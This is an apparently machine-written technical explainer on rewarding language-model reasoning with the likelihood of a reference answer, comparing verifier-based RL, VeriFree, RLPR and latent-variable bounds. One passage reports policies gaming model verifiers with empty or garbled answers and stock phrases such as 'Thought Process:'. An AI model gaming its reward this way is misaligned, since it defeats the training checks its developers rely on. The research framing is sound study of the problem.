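# Reference-answer likelihood and information gain as rewards for reasoning steps

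## Training reasoning with and without an answer checker

A language model can learn to reason by trial and error. It writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a training program rewards the attempt. One way to compute the reward is reference-answer likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the answer stored with the question (the reference answer, $y^*$) after writing its reasoning. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable gets a higher reward. This method doesn't require checking whether the model's own answer is right, which makes it attractive for fields such as law and healthcare, where no simple program can check answers.

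A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples the next token from those probabilities. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace $z$, then a final answer $y$. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy because it chooses an action (the next token) in each situation (the question $x$ and the text so far).

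Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, is simpler than reinforcement learning. But a typical question bank contains answers without the reasoning behind them, and a model trained only on those answers gets no practice in reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning traces, so training needs only a score for each trace.

### How a checker rewards reasoning

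The standard reward comes from a verifier, a program or model that decides whether a generated answer is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training with this kind of reward. For grade-school word problems, its verifier extracts the last number in the output and compares it with the stored answer. A match receives a fixed reward and anything else receives zero. The training objective also subtracts a penalty for moving far from the starting model. On GSM8K, a test made of such problems, this training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 84.3% to 87.6%, while a 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

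Policy gradients turn the scores into learning. For each sampled output, the training program works out which small change to the model's weights would make that output more probable, then moves the weights that way in proportion to the reward. The plainest version, which Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, use as their example, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R \;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)\,\right]$$

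$\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model writes trace $z$ and answer $y$ given $x$, $R$ for the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over sampled outputs. The rule reinforces every token of a rewarded output, including those that did not help.

Raw rewards make this a noisy way to learn. If a question is easy and nearly every output earns 1, the rule pushes all of them up and hardly separates the good from the better. The usual remedy is a group baseline: the policy answers the same question several times, and the program compares each output with its group. In the version that Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give for GRPO (group relative policy optimization, the commonest algorithm for RLVR), output $i$ gets the advantage

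$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

where $R_i$ is the output's own reward, $\bar{R}$ the average reward in its group, and $s$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread. (A small constant added to $s$ prevents division by zero.) The advantage then takes the place of $R$ in the policy gradient. With four outputs, one of them correct, the correct one gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. With four wrong outputs every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

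### Where checking fails

Rule-based verifiers can reject correct answers that are written in a different form from the reference. If the reference reads "3 hours" and the model answers "180 minutes", a verifier may mark it wrong. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give this example in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They tested three popular maths verifiers on the outputs of a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 99% of the answers that the verifiers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and below 60% on general science questions. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models than from weak ones, because the stronger models solved harder problems whose answers took more complicated forms.

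Verifiers reject some correct answers for trivial reasons. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Four common verifier configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. One of the four also accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. Better string handling would fix most of these errors, so they are a weak argument for giving up verifiers in mathematics.

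Free-form answers are harder to check with rules. In the exam data of Su and colleagues, only 60.3% of mathematics questions had a single-term numerical answer that rules can check, and across many subjects the share was 45.4%. Their school mathematics reference answers average between 34 and 54 words, compared with about one word in GSM8K. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.2% on mathematics after reinforcement learning with a rule that looks for the reference answer in the output, compared with 45.7% after fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. This advantage nearly disappeared on college exam questions from 48 subjects, where the scores were 24.2% and 23.1%.

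The common solution is to have a second language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and this can work. Su and colleagues found that a 72-billion-parameter judge, given the reference answer, agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o, though agreement between two models doesn't prove that either is right. Huang and colleagues had a small model recheck the answers their rule-based verifier had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy gained 2.3 points on mathematics tests, and training took about a quarter longer.

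Problems start when the policy learns which wrong answers the judge will accept. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier to be more accurate, it did better on a fixed set of answers but worse in training, because the policy found patterns that fooled it. Empty characters and garbled text fooled the verifiers that write out an analysis before their verdict. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", and another experiment in which five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. Across 58 studies, they conclude that the rate of errors matters less than whether the policy can find and repeat them. Random errors mostly slow learning, but wrongful acceptances that the policy can trigger at will may make training fail.

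### Rewards for the outcome and rewards for each step

A verdict on the final answer is an outcome reward, a single number for the whole output. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a verifier exists, but they are sparse and do not show which part of the trace caused the success or failure. A step reward, which most papers call a process reward, scores each segment of the trace, such as a sentence, a paragraph or one search turn. Step rewards give denser feedback but are harder to obtain. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that models trained to score steps have improved mathematical reasoning more than models that score only outcomes.

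The main difficulty is labeling the steps. People can mark them by hand, but Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the best-known collection of marked steps, are wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic alternative, in which a model completes a partial trace many times and the latest step is scored by the fraction of attempts that reach the reference answer. This requires many continuations for every step and a verifier for every continuation. Reference likelihood is a shortcut that compares how probable the reference answer is before and after the step.

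### Scoring the reference answer instead

For example, a question might be "On what ground can a buyer sue a seller who never delivers the goods?", with the reference answer "breach of contract". If the policy writes a trace about agreements and duties and concludes that "the seller broke the agreement", a string-matching verifier gives the answer a reward of zero because its wording doesn't match the reference.

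In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) replace the model's own answer with the reference answer and feed the edited text back to the model. The model computes next-token probabilities at every position at once, so one forward pass, meaning one run of the network over the text, gives the probability of "breach" after the trace, of "of" after "breach", and of "contract" after "breach of", without generating anything new. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead stop the policy before it writes an answer. They also choose the cutoff point carefully, because a punctuation mark at the join can merge with its neighbours into different tokens and disrupt training.

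The scorer is the model that computes these probabilities. In both methods, the policy is its own scorer. Other methods use a lagged copy of the policy or a model that stays frozen during training.

Suppose each word of "breach of contract" is one token. Without the trace, the scorer gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.90. After the trace, it gives them 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. The rewards in the literature summarize these six numbers in different ways.

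| Quantity | How to compute it | Without the trace | With the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability reward | Product of the token probabilities | 0.0315 | 0.304 |
| Mean-probability reward | Average of the token probabilities | 0.55 | 0.717 |
| Log-probability reward, total | Sum of their natural logarithms | −3.46 | −1.19 |
| Log-probability reward, per token | That sum divided by three | −1.15 | −0.40 |
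| Perplexity | Exponential of the negative per-token figure | 3.17 | 1.49 |

The product is the reference likelihood, the probability that the model would write exactly this answer after this trace. Lower perplexity means that the model predicted the answer better, while for the other measures higher is better. The column without the trace is the no-reasoning baseline. Some methods use the values in the right-hand column directly as the reward. Others subtract the baseline first, as Yu and colleagues do with the mean, which leaves 0.167 in this example.

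The likelihood gain is the rise in the total log-probability, here 2.27 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms), which means the reference became 9.7 times as probable. Almost all of the gain, 2.08 nats, comes from the single word "breach", whose probability rose from 0.05 to 0.40. The same word accounts for only 70% of the rise in the mean token probability, so how much one surprising token can dominate the reward depends on the choice of summary. Likelihood gains also add up along a trace. If a first step raises the reference likelihood from 0.0315 to 0.10 and a second raises it to 0.304, the gains are 1.16 and 1.11 nats, which sum to the same 2.27.

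Many papers call this quantity information gain, but others use that name for entropy reduction, which is the fall in the model's uncertainty over all possible answers, regardless of which answer becomes more likely. The table doesn't contain enough information to compute entropy reduction, which also depends on the probability of every other answer.

With a group baseline, these rewards let the policy learn from questions that it never gets right. Four traces that all end in wrong answers may still give the reference answer likelihoods of 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. Their advantages are then 1.64, −0.05, −0.70 and −0.89. With a verifier, all four advantages would be zero. The drawback is that dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Likelihoods a hundred times smaller would give the same advantages, so the policy would train just as hard on differences between traces that all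 make the reference answer nearly impossible. Yu and colleagues limit this problem by dropping questions whose rewards barely vary. The group baseline also makes the no-reasoning baseline partly redundant. The no-reasoning baseline is the same for every trace in a group, so subtracting it doesn't change the advantages unless the method also sets negative results to zero.

### Rewards that use no reference

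Some methods also reward a model with its own probabilities, but don't need a reference answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary, averaged over the output. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards low entropy in the model's predictions. Other methods sample many answers and treat the most frequent one as correct.

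In an early experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with self-certainty as the only reward. Its score on a test of similar problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% when it was trained with the correct answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewards of this type make a model more confident in the answers it already found most probable, which helps as long as its confidence tracks correctness. In the paper's experiments, performance rose and then fell under every such method, and the timing of the fall depended more on the model's initial probabilities than on engineering choices. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

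Suppose a trace for the breach-of-contract question leads the model to answer "fraud" with probability 0.95. A reward equal to the model's probability for its own answer would be 0.95. A reward equal to its probability for the reference answer, "breach of contract", would be at most 0.05, because the probabilities of all possible answers cannot sum to more than 1. A fixed reference therefore keeps a model from earning reward merely by agreeing with itself. However, Yang and colleagues observe that having someone write a separate answer for every task remains close to direct human supervision.

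### The cases for and against

Researchers give four reasons for using reference likelihood as a reward. First, it can replace the verifier, which is the goal of both VeriFree (Zhou and colleagues) and RLPR. Second, it follows from treating the trace as a hidden variable, an unobserved step between question and answer, and training the model to make the observed answer probable. Third, it could serve as a pretraining signal on ordinary text, with the next words of a document as the reference and no need for a question bank. Fourth, it can measure the progress each step of a trace makes towards the answer. The objection is that a step can make the right answer more probable without being true or valid. A trace with a guess of "breach of contract" in its first line and nonsense after it may receive as much reward as one that derives the answer.

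## The case for answer probability as a replacement for the checker

A checker scores an answer that the policy has sampled, so its verdict depends partly on chance. After the same trace, the policy might write "breach of contract" on one attempt and "fraud" on the next. VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, removes this source of noise by not sampling an answer. It rewards a trace with the probability that the policy then assigns to the reference answer, which equals the average verdict an exact-match checker would give over every answer the policy could write next.

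### From a verdict to a probability

Suppose each question has exactly one correct answer string, $y^*$. An exact-match verifier gives a reward of 1 if the policy's answer $y$ is identical to $y^*$ and 0 otherwise, written $\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}$. Training with this verifier maximizes the average reward over traces and answers:

$$J_{\text{Verifier}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\right]$$

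For a fixed trace, the inner average multiplies the probability of each possible answer by its reward and adds up the results. Every term is zero except the one for $y^*$:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\} = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

What remains is the VeriFree objective, in which the sampled answer no longer appears:

$$J_{\text{VeriFree}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

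In the contract example, the likelihood of the reference answer after the trace was 0.304, so a checker that marked a thousand answers sampled after that trace would accept about 304 of them. VeriFree computes this likelihood in one forward pass.

The equality holds only for exact matching. Most rule-based verifiers for mathematics are designed to accept "1.6" when the reference is "8/5", and a model verifier should accept "contract breach" for "breach of contract". If the policy would write "breach of contract" with probability 0.304 and "contract breach" with probability 0.40 after the trace, its chance of answering correctly is 0.704, but VeriFree gives a reward of only 0.304. Gupta and Joshi describe this as a trade-off in which VeriFree avoids model verifiers' error of accepting wrong answers but takes on exact matching's error of rejecting correct ones.

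The trade does less harm than the example suggests, because training compares traces for the same question. Suppose the reference wording gets about 40% of the probability of all correct answers, whatever the trace. A trace with a 0.8 chance of a correct answer then gets a reward of 0.32, and one with a 0.2 chance gets 0.08, so the better trace still ranks higher. The ranking can be wrong when different traces lead to different wordings. Zhou and colleagues tried rewarding several equivalent answers to each mathematics question, and scores improved only slightly.

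VeriFree removes the easiest ways to cheat a model verifier. Policies have learned to get these verifiers to approve empty answers and stock openings. Such answers earn nothing under VeriFree, because the reward does not depend on the policy's own answer. The policy can raise its reward only by making the reference answer more probable.

### Less noise in the gradient

Zhou and colleagues prove that their gradient estimate never has a higher variance than the verifier's. An example that considers only the rewards shows why. Suppose the policy writes each of two traces half the time. The reference answer has a probability of 0.304 after the first trace and 0.05 after the second, which argues for fraud. The verifier's reward is 1 in 17.7% of attempts and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.146. The probability reward equals the reference answer's probability after each trace, so its variance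 is only 0.016. Almost nine tenths of the verifier's variance comes from the choice of answer after the trace, which does not affect which trace is better.

The proof applies the same split to the gradient. Write $\hat{G}$ for the estimate from a single sample. For a fixed trace, the average of $\hat{G}_{\text{Verifier}}$ over all possible answers is exactly $\hat{G}_{\text{VeriFree}}$. The law of total variance then gives

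$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{G}_{\text{Verifier}}) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathrm{Var}_y(\hat{G}_{\text{Verifier}} \mid z)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_z(\hat{G}_{\text{VeriFree}})$$

The first term on the right is an average of variances, so it can't be negative. Averaging part of a random estimate exactly, where possible, never makes the estimate noisier. Statisticians call this technique Rao-Blackwellization.

How much this helps depends on how uncertain the answer still is when the policy finishes reasoning. Many traces end by stating their conclusion, so little uncertainty remains. If the reference answer had a probability of 0.99 after one of the two traces and 0.01 after the other, the verifier's variance would be 0.250 and VeriFree's would be 0.240, only 4% lower. Both methods also still need a group baseline to reduce the noise from sampling the traces.

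### Two terms in the gradient

The model's weights affect the VeriFree objective in two places. They determine how likely the policy is to write the trace, and they determine the reward, since the policy is its own scorer. Differentiating both gives

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{VeriFree}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\right)\right]$$

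The first term in the inner brackets, the reasoning term, is the ordinary policy gradient with the reference likelihood as the reward. The second, the reference answer term, is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, weighted by that likelihood. The weight is ten times as large after a trace that gives the reference answer a likelihood of 0.30 as after one that gives it 0.03.

Zhou and colleagues explain the weight with a trace that subtracts some apples and arrives at 7 when the correct answer is 6. Fine-tuning at full weight would train the model to write "6" after reasoning its way to 7. Because "6" is unlikely after that trace, the weight is small and nearly removes this training signal.

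The reference answer term also teaches the model the references' wording. As the model shifts probability from "contract breach" to the reference's "breach of contract", the reward gets closer to the true chance of a correct answer. Part of any rise in the reward during training may therefore come from learned wording rather than better reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues sample eight traces per question and subtract a baseline in the reasoning term. The baseline for each trace is the average reward of the other traces, as in RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). For example, four traces with likelihoods of 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03 would have advantages of 0.233, −0.007, −0.100 and −0.127. Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so likelihoods a hundred times smaller would give advantages a hundred times smaller. The policy therefore learns little from a question when the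 reference answer is very unlikely after every trace. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing the baseline lowered final accuracy by more than 3 points.

### Joining the trace to the reference answer

The policy is prompted to put its final answer inside a pair of tags. Swapping in the reference answer right after the opening tag might mean training on a token sequence that the policy could not have sampled, because the tokenizer can merge the angle bracket that ends the tag with whatever follows it.

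VeriFree ends the trace at `<answer`, leaving off the tag's closing `>`. Standard vocabularies have no token that joins "r" and `>`, so a token boundary always falls between them. A special token could also mark the boundary in principle, but the base model was not trained on one and might perform worse. When Zhou and colleagues ended the trace after the full tag instead, training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model became unstable.

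### VeriFree against a model verifier

For the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models, which are open-weight models with no instruction tuning, at sizes of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They started with questions gathered from the web, kept those with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens, and had a 72-billion-parameter model remove poor examples. About 61,000 questions across many subjects remained. The length limit suits the method because the product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.48 for seven tokens and about 0.00003 for a hundred.

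The comparison models learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier fine-tuned on judgements by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both groups then took multiple-choice tests, which are simple to grade. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions in 14 subject categories, and SuperGPQA has about 26,000 in 285 graduate-level disciplines.

| Model size | Test | Base model | Trained with the verifier | Trained with VeriFree |
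|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 1.7B | SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B | SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B | SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

These averages are the same in the May 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Most of the improvement occurred with either reward. The 8-billion-parameter model learned faster with VeriFree, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the lower variance.

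It's hard to attribute VeriFree's small leads to the reward alone. The verifier runs also had a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted answer and another of up to 0.5 for an answer whose length differed from the reference, so the two groups had slightly different objectives. The models trained with VeriFree also wrote longer responses where they led on MMLU-Pro, with an average length of 776 against 594 at 8 billion parameters. At 1.7 billion, both scores and lengths were about the same. Evaluation choices can also change scores more than the choice of reward did. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scores 47.2 on MMLU-Pro in this setup, but the verifier's developers report 51.6.

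Smaller tests gave mixed results. On GPQA-Diamond, a short set of graduate-level science questions, the published version compares the two 8-billion-parameter models under six sampling settings. The VeriFree model scored higher in three and the model trained with the verifier scored higher in the other three. On Minerva, a test of quantitative science problems with free-form answers, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.2 before training, 39.0 after training with the verifier and 30.5 after training with VeriFree.

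Zhou and colleagues tested the derivation more closely on 12,000 mathematics problems, where a rule-based verifier works well and most answers are short. They trained the 4-billion-parameter base model once with each reward, and the scores nearly matched, as expected from the theory.

| Test | Rule-based verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| Minerva | 42.65 | 42.65 |
| OlympiadBench | 50.1 | 50.2 |
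| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.6 |

The tie on Minerva suggests that the earlier drop to 30.5 came more from the web questions and their very short answers than from the reward.

The result also holds outside Qwen3. A 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 3, Meta's open-weight family, scored 36.2 on MMLU-Pro when trained with VeriFree and 35.5 when trained with the verifier. Its base version scored only 5.2, mostly because it followed instructions poorly.

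Zhou and colleagues also tracked the average reference likelihood while the 8-billion-parameter model trained. It correlated with accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 0.82, which they take as a sign that the likelihood measures reasoning ability. This is weak evidence, since both quantities rise during successful training and any two rising curves correlate. To work as a reward, the likelihood should be higher for traces that lead to correct answers than for other traces on the same question.

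### Agreement with human judgement

Yu and colleagues tested this directly in their RLPR paper. They took a set of general questions and a set of mathematics questions, had a publicly released reasoning model answer each question eight times, and asked people to mark the answers. They kept 50 questions from each set, all with both correct and incorrect answers, and checked whether different rewards ranked the correct answers above the incorrect ones.

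The measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three correct responses score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and two incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The correct response scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

| Reward | General questions | Mathematics |
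|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 1.5B model verifier | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Mean-probability reward | about 0.90 | at least 0.94 |

For a verifier that only says yes or no, the AUC is

$$\frac{1 + \text{share of correct responses accepted} - \text{share of incorrect responses accepted}}{2}$$

A rule that never accepted a wrong answer but recognized only 22% of the correct ones would have an AUC of 0.61. That fits Yu and colleagues' explanation that the rules miss correct answers in unfamiliar wording. In mathematics the rules were already almost as good as the probabilities, so there was little to gain from replacing them.

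The probabilities in this test came from Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. Even the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, ranked responses better than the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on both sets. A scorer can apparently detect that a trace leads to the reference answer without being able to solve the problem itself.

With only fifty questions, a gap of 0.02 in mathematics could be chance, though a gap of 0.2 on general questions is unlikely to be. The people marked only final answers, so the test doesn't show whether the probabilities also favour sound reasoning. It also used fixed responses from a model that had never trained on this reward. A policy that trains on the reward may learn to produce traces that raise the probability without improving the answer, and Gupta and Joshi warn that accuracy on fixed responses poorly predicts what happens in training.

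The numbers in the table are for RLPR's reward, which averages the token probabilities where VeriFree multiplies them. Yu and colleagues found that the average agreed better with the human marks on both sets, but it no longer equals the probability of an exact match. An average of 0.717 means that the model would get about 72% of the reference tokens right if it predicted each one with the correct tokens before it. This is the expected score from a more lenient checker that gives partial credit. A trace that leads to "breach of warranty" can earn much of that credit.

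### RLPR's training results

Yu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model of Qwen2.5, the generation before Qwen3, on about 77,000 non-mathematical questions from the same web collection. RLPR differs from VeriFree in its averaging, baseline subtraction and filtering. Its gradient also has no reference-answer term and reinforces the policy's whole output, including the final answer the policy generates.

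They compared it with several other methods on seven tests. Three of those methods had also trained on general questions. The first used a rule-based verifier on the same questions. The second was General Reasoner, the source of the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. The third was VeriFree, which they reproduced from its official code. The table shows the overall averages and the results on four of the tests. TheoremQA consists of science problems that require applying a theorem.

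| Method | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | TheoremQA | Minerva | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.3 | 32.4 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 40.9 |
| VeriFree | 53.8 | 36.7 | 47.6 | 49.0 | 49.4 |
| General Reasoner | 55.4 | 37.4 | 52.1 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| RLVR with rules | 55.1 | 36.2 | 52.2 | 54.9 | 52.6 |
| RLPR | 56.0 | 37.6 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 53.6 |

RLPR has the highest average, but it beats the rule-based verifier by only one point. This is surprising because its reward agrees much better with human marks, with an AUC of about 0.90 compared with 0.61 for the verifier. Apparently, training with a verifier that misses most correct answers but rarely accepts wrong ones still produces most of the improvement that a better reward does. Gupta and Joshi report a similar case in which a verifier far more accurate than a common rule-based one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

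RLPR's lead was larger on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, where it averaged 42.3 and the rule-based verifier 38.5. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the scores were 26.0 and 25.3. The rule-based runs on both models omitted the usual filter for questions that are too easy or too hard, because it would have removed over 90% of the data. The missing filter may explain part of the difference on Llama.

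Answer probabilities can also supplement a verifier. When Yu and colleagues added their probability-based reward to a rule-based one for training on mathematics, the TheoremQA score rose from 44.8 to 48.8, while the Minerva score fell from 50.0 to 49.0.

### Why the two papers rank VeriFree differently

Zhou and colleagues found that VeriFree performed as well as, or slightly better than, training with a model verifier. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, it came last of the four methods trained on general questions, 2.6 points behind General Reasoner. Zhou and colleagues had released results only for Qwen3, so Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree themselves on Qwen2.5, and the method may work better with Qwen3.

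The choice of tests matters too. VeriFree trailed General Reasoner by 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.7 on GPQA-Diamond, both multiple-choice tests. It trailed by 4.5 points on TheoremQA and 2.7 on Minerva, where the model writes its own answer. Zhou and colleagues' main tests were multiple-choice, and their own 8-billion-parameter model did badly on Minerva. The papers therefore disagree less than their averages suggest. Both show VeriFree doing relatively well on multiple-choice tests, and both have at least one poor result on free-form answers.

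The two groups also sampled and graded answers differently. Zhou and colleagues mostly took the model's most probable output and graded mathematics with a rule-based program. Yu and colleagues sampled answers at random from the model's probabilities, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and graded them with language models, using GPT-4.1 for the harder tests. Random sampling can change how methods compare. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested several of these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models in a single setup. Log-probability rewards often did worse than an ordinary verifier when the models sampled their answers, but the gap closed when they gave their most probable answers. Gupta and Joshi note that the same method gets different scores from different graders and recommend that every paper name its grader.

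The effect of the prompt is less clear. Yu and colleagues tried both VeriFree's original prompt and their own with the 7-billion-parameter model, and reported results with the original because it worked better. In a separate test of three prompts with a 3-billion-parameter model, the original was the one that lowered VeriFree's average, by 8 points at step 400. RLPR performed about equally well with all three.

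The amount of training may have differed as well. VeriFree's published recipe uses 16 questions per step, so training the 8-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps covers 48,000 questions, less than one pass through the data. RLPR uses 768 questions per step and covers about the same number in 63 steps.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward, so the ranking of VeriFree below General Reasoner may not carry over to other models or tests. The broader result is better supported: both groups found that a probability reward can train a model about as well as a verifier when the reference answers are short. However, a probability reward requires a reference answer for every question. Some programming tasks come with tests that a solution must pass but no reference solution, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier may be the only option for these tasks.

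## The case for treating reasoning as a hidden variable

VeriFree maximizes the reference answer's probability, averaged over the traces the policy might write. Another family of methods maximizes the logarithm of that same average. The argument for doing so comes from statistics. Since question banks leave out the reasoning, the trace is a hidden (or latent) variable, an unobserved cause of the observed answer. The usual way to fit a model with a hidden variable is to make the observed data as probable as possible, averaging over every value the hidden variable might have had. For one question, that means maximizing

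$$\log P_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

On a single question, the logarithm doesn't change which policy is best, because anything that raises the average also raises its log. It matters when one set of weights has to trade off performance on many questions. Suppose the policy gives the reference answer to an easy question with probability 0.5 and to a hard one with probability 0.001. Making each answer 10% more probable adds 0.05 to the first probability and only 0.0001 to the second, so training on probabilities mostly favors the easy question. The same change adds about 0.095 to the log probability of each answer.

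*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to explain why STaR (self-taught reasoner), an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful traces, tends to neglect hard questions. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by VeriFree's first author, finds the same bias in ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. In its analysis, plain reinforcement learning weights each question by the policy's accuracy on it, $P$, while GRPO weights it by $\sqrt{P/(1-P)}$. A question that the policy gets right half the time counts 50 times as much as one it gets right 1% of the time under plain reinforcement learning, and about 10 times as much under GRPO.

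### Lower bounds on the log-probability

The average runs over every possible trace, so nobody can compute it exactly. A few sampled traces give an unbiased estimate of the average, but the log of that estimate tends to be too low. The methods therefore maximize a lower bound on the true log-probability, because the bound is easier to estimate from samples.

The simplest bound uses Jensen's inequality. The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so an average of logs is never greater than the log of the average:

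$$\log \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average log-probability reward, which can be far below the left-hand side. Suppose the policy writes each of two traces half the time, and the reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.01 after the other. The mean of the logs is −2.36, while the log of the mean is −0.79. The bound can even rank the worse of two policies higher. A policy that gave the reference answer a probability of 0.1 after every trace would score −2.30, slightly better than −2.36, although it would answer correctly 10% of the time instead of 45.5%.

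Drawing the traces from another distribution can tighten the bound. Let $q(z)$ be any distribution over traces that the policy could write. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the average, then applying Jensen's inequality, gives

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)}{q(z)}\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

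The left-hand side still equals $\log P_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average log-ratio of a trace's probability under $q$ to its probability under the policy, taken over traces drawn from $q$. The divergence grows as $q$ puts more weight on traces that are unlikely under the policy. If $q$ is the policy itself, the divergence is zero and the ELBO reduces to the simple Jensen bound.

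The bound becomes exact when $q$ is the posterior, the distribution of traces given both the question and the answer:

$$p(z \mid x, y^*) = \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)}{P_\theta(y^* \mid x)}$$

In the example, the posterior gives the better trace a probability of 98.9%. The expected log-probability is then −0.155 and the KL term is 0.633, so the bound is −0.79, which equals the true value. Sampling from the exact posterior is rarely practical for a language model, so most methods approximate it with a model that is given the answer before it writes the trace.

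Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, tighten the bound without such a model. They sample $n$ traces from the policy and average their likelihoods before taking the log:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(n)} = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, \dots, z_n}\left[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_i)\right]$$

For the two-trace example, this multi-sample bound is −2.36 with one sample, −1.57 with two and −1.05 with four, and it approaches −0.79 as $n$ grows. One good trace in the group keeps the log from falling very low.

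### TRICE and LaTRO

TRICE, a method from Phan and colleagues, is designed to sample from the posterior itself. It stores one trace per question, initially generated from a prompt that may include the answer. In each round, the policy writes a new trace from the question alone. If the new trace leads to the right answer, it replaces the stored one. Training then makes whichever trace is stored more probable. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which repeated random replacements gradually produce samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. A correction term also makes wrong traces less probable, which reduces noise.

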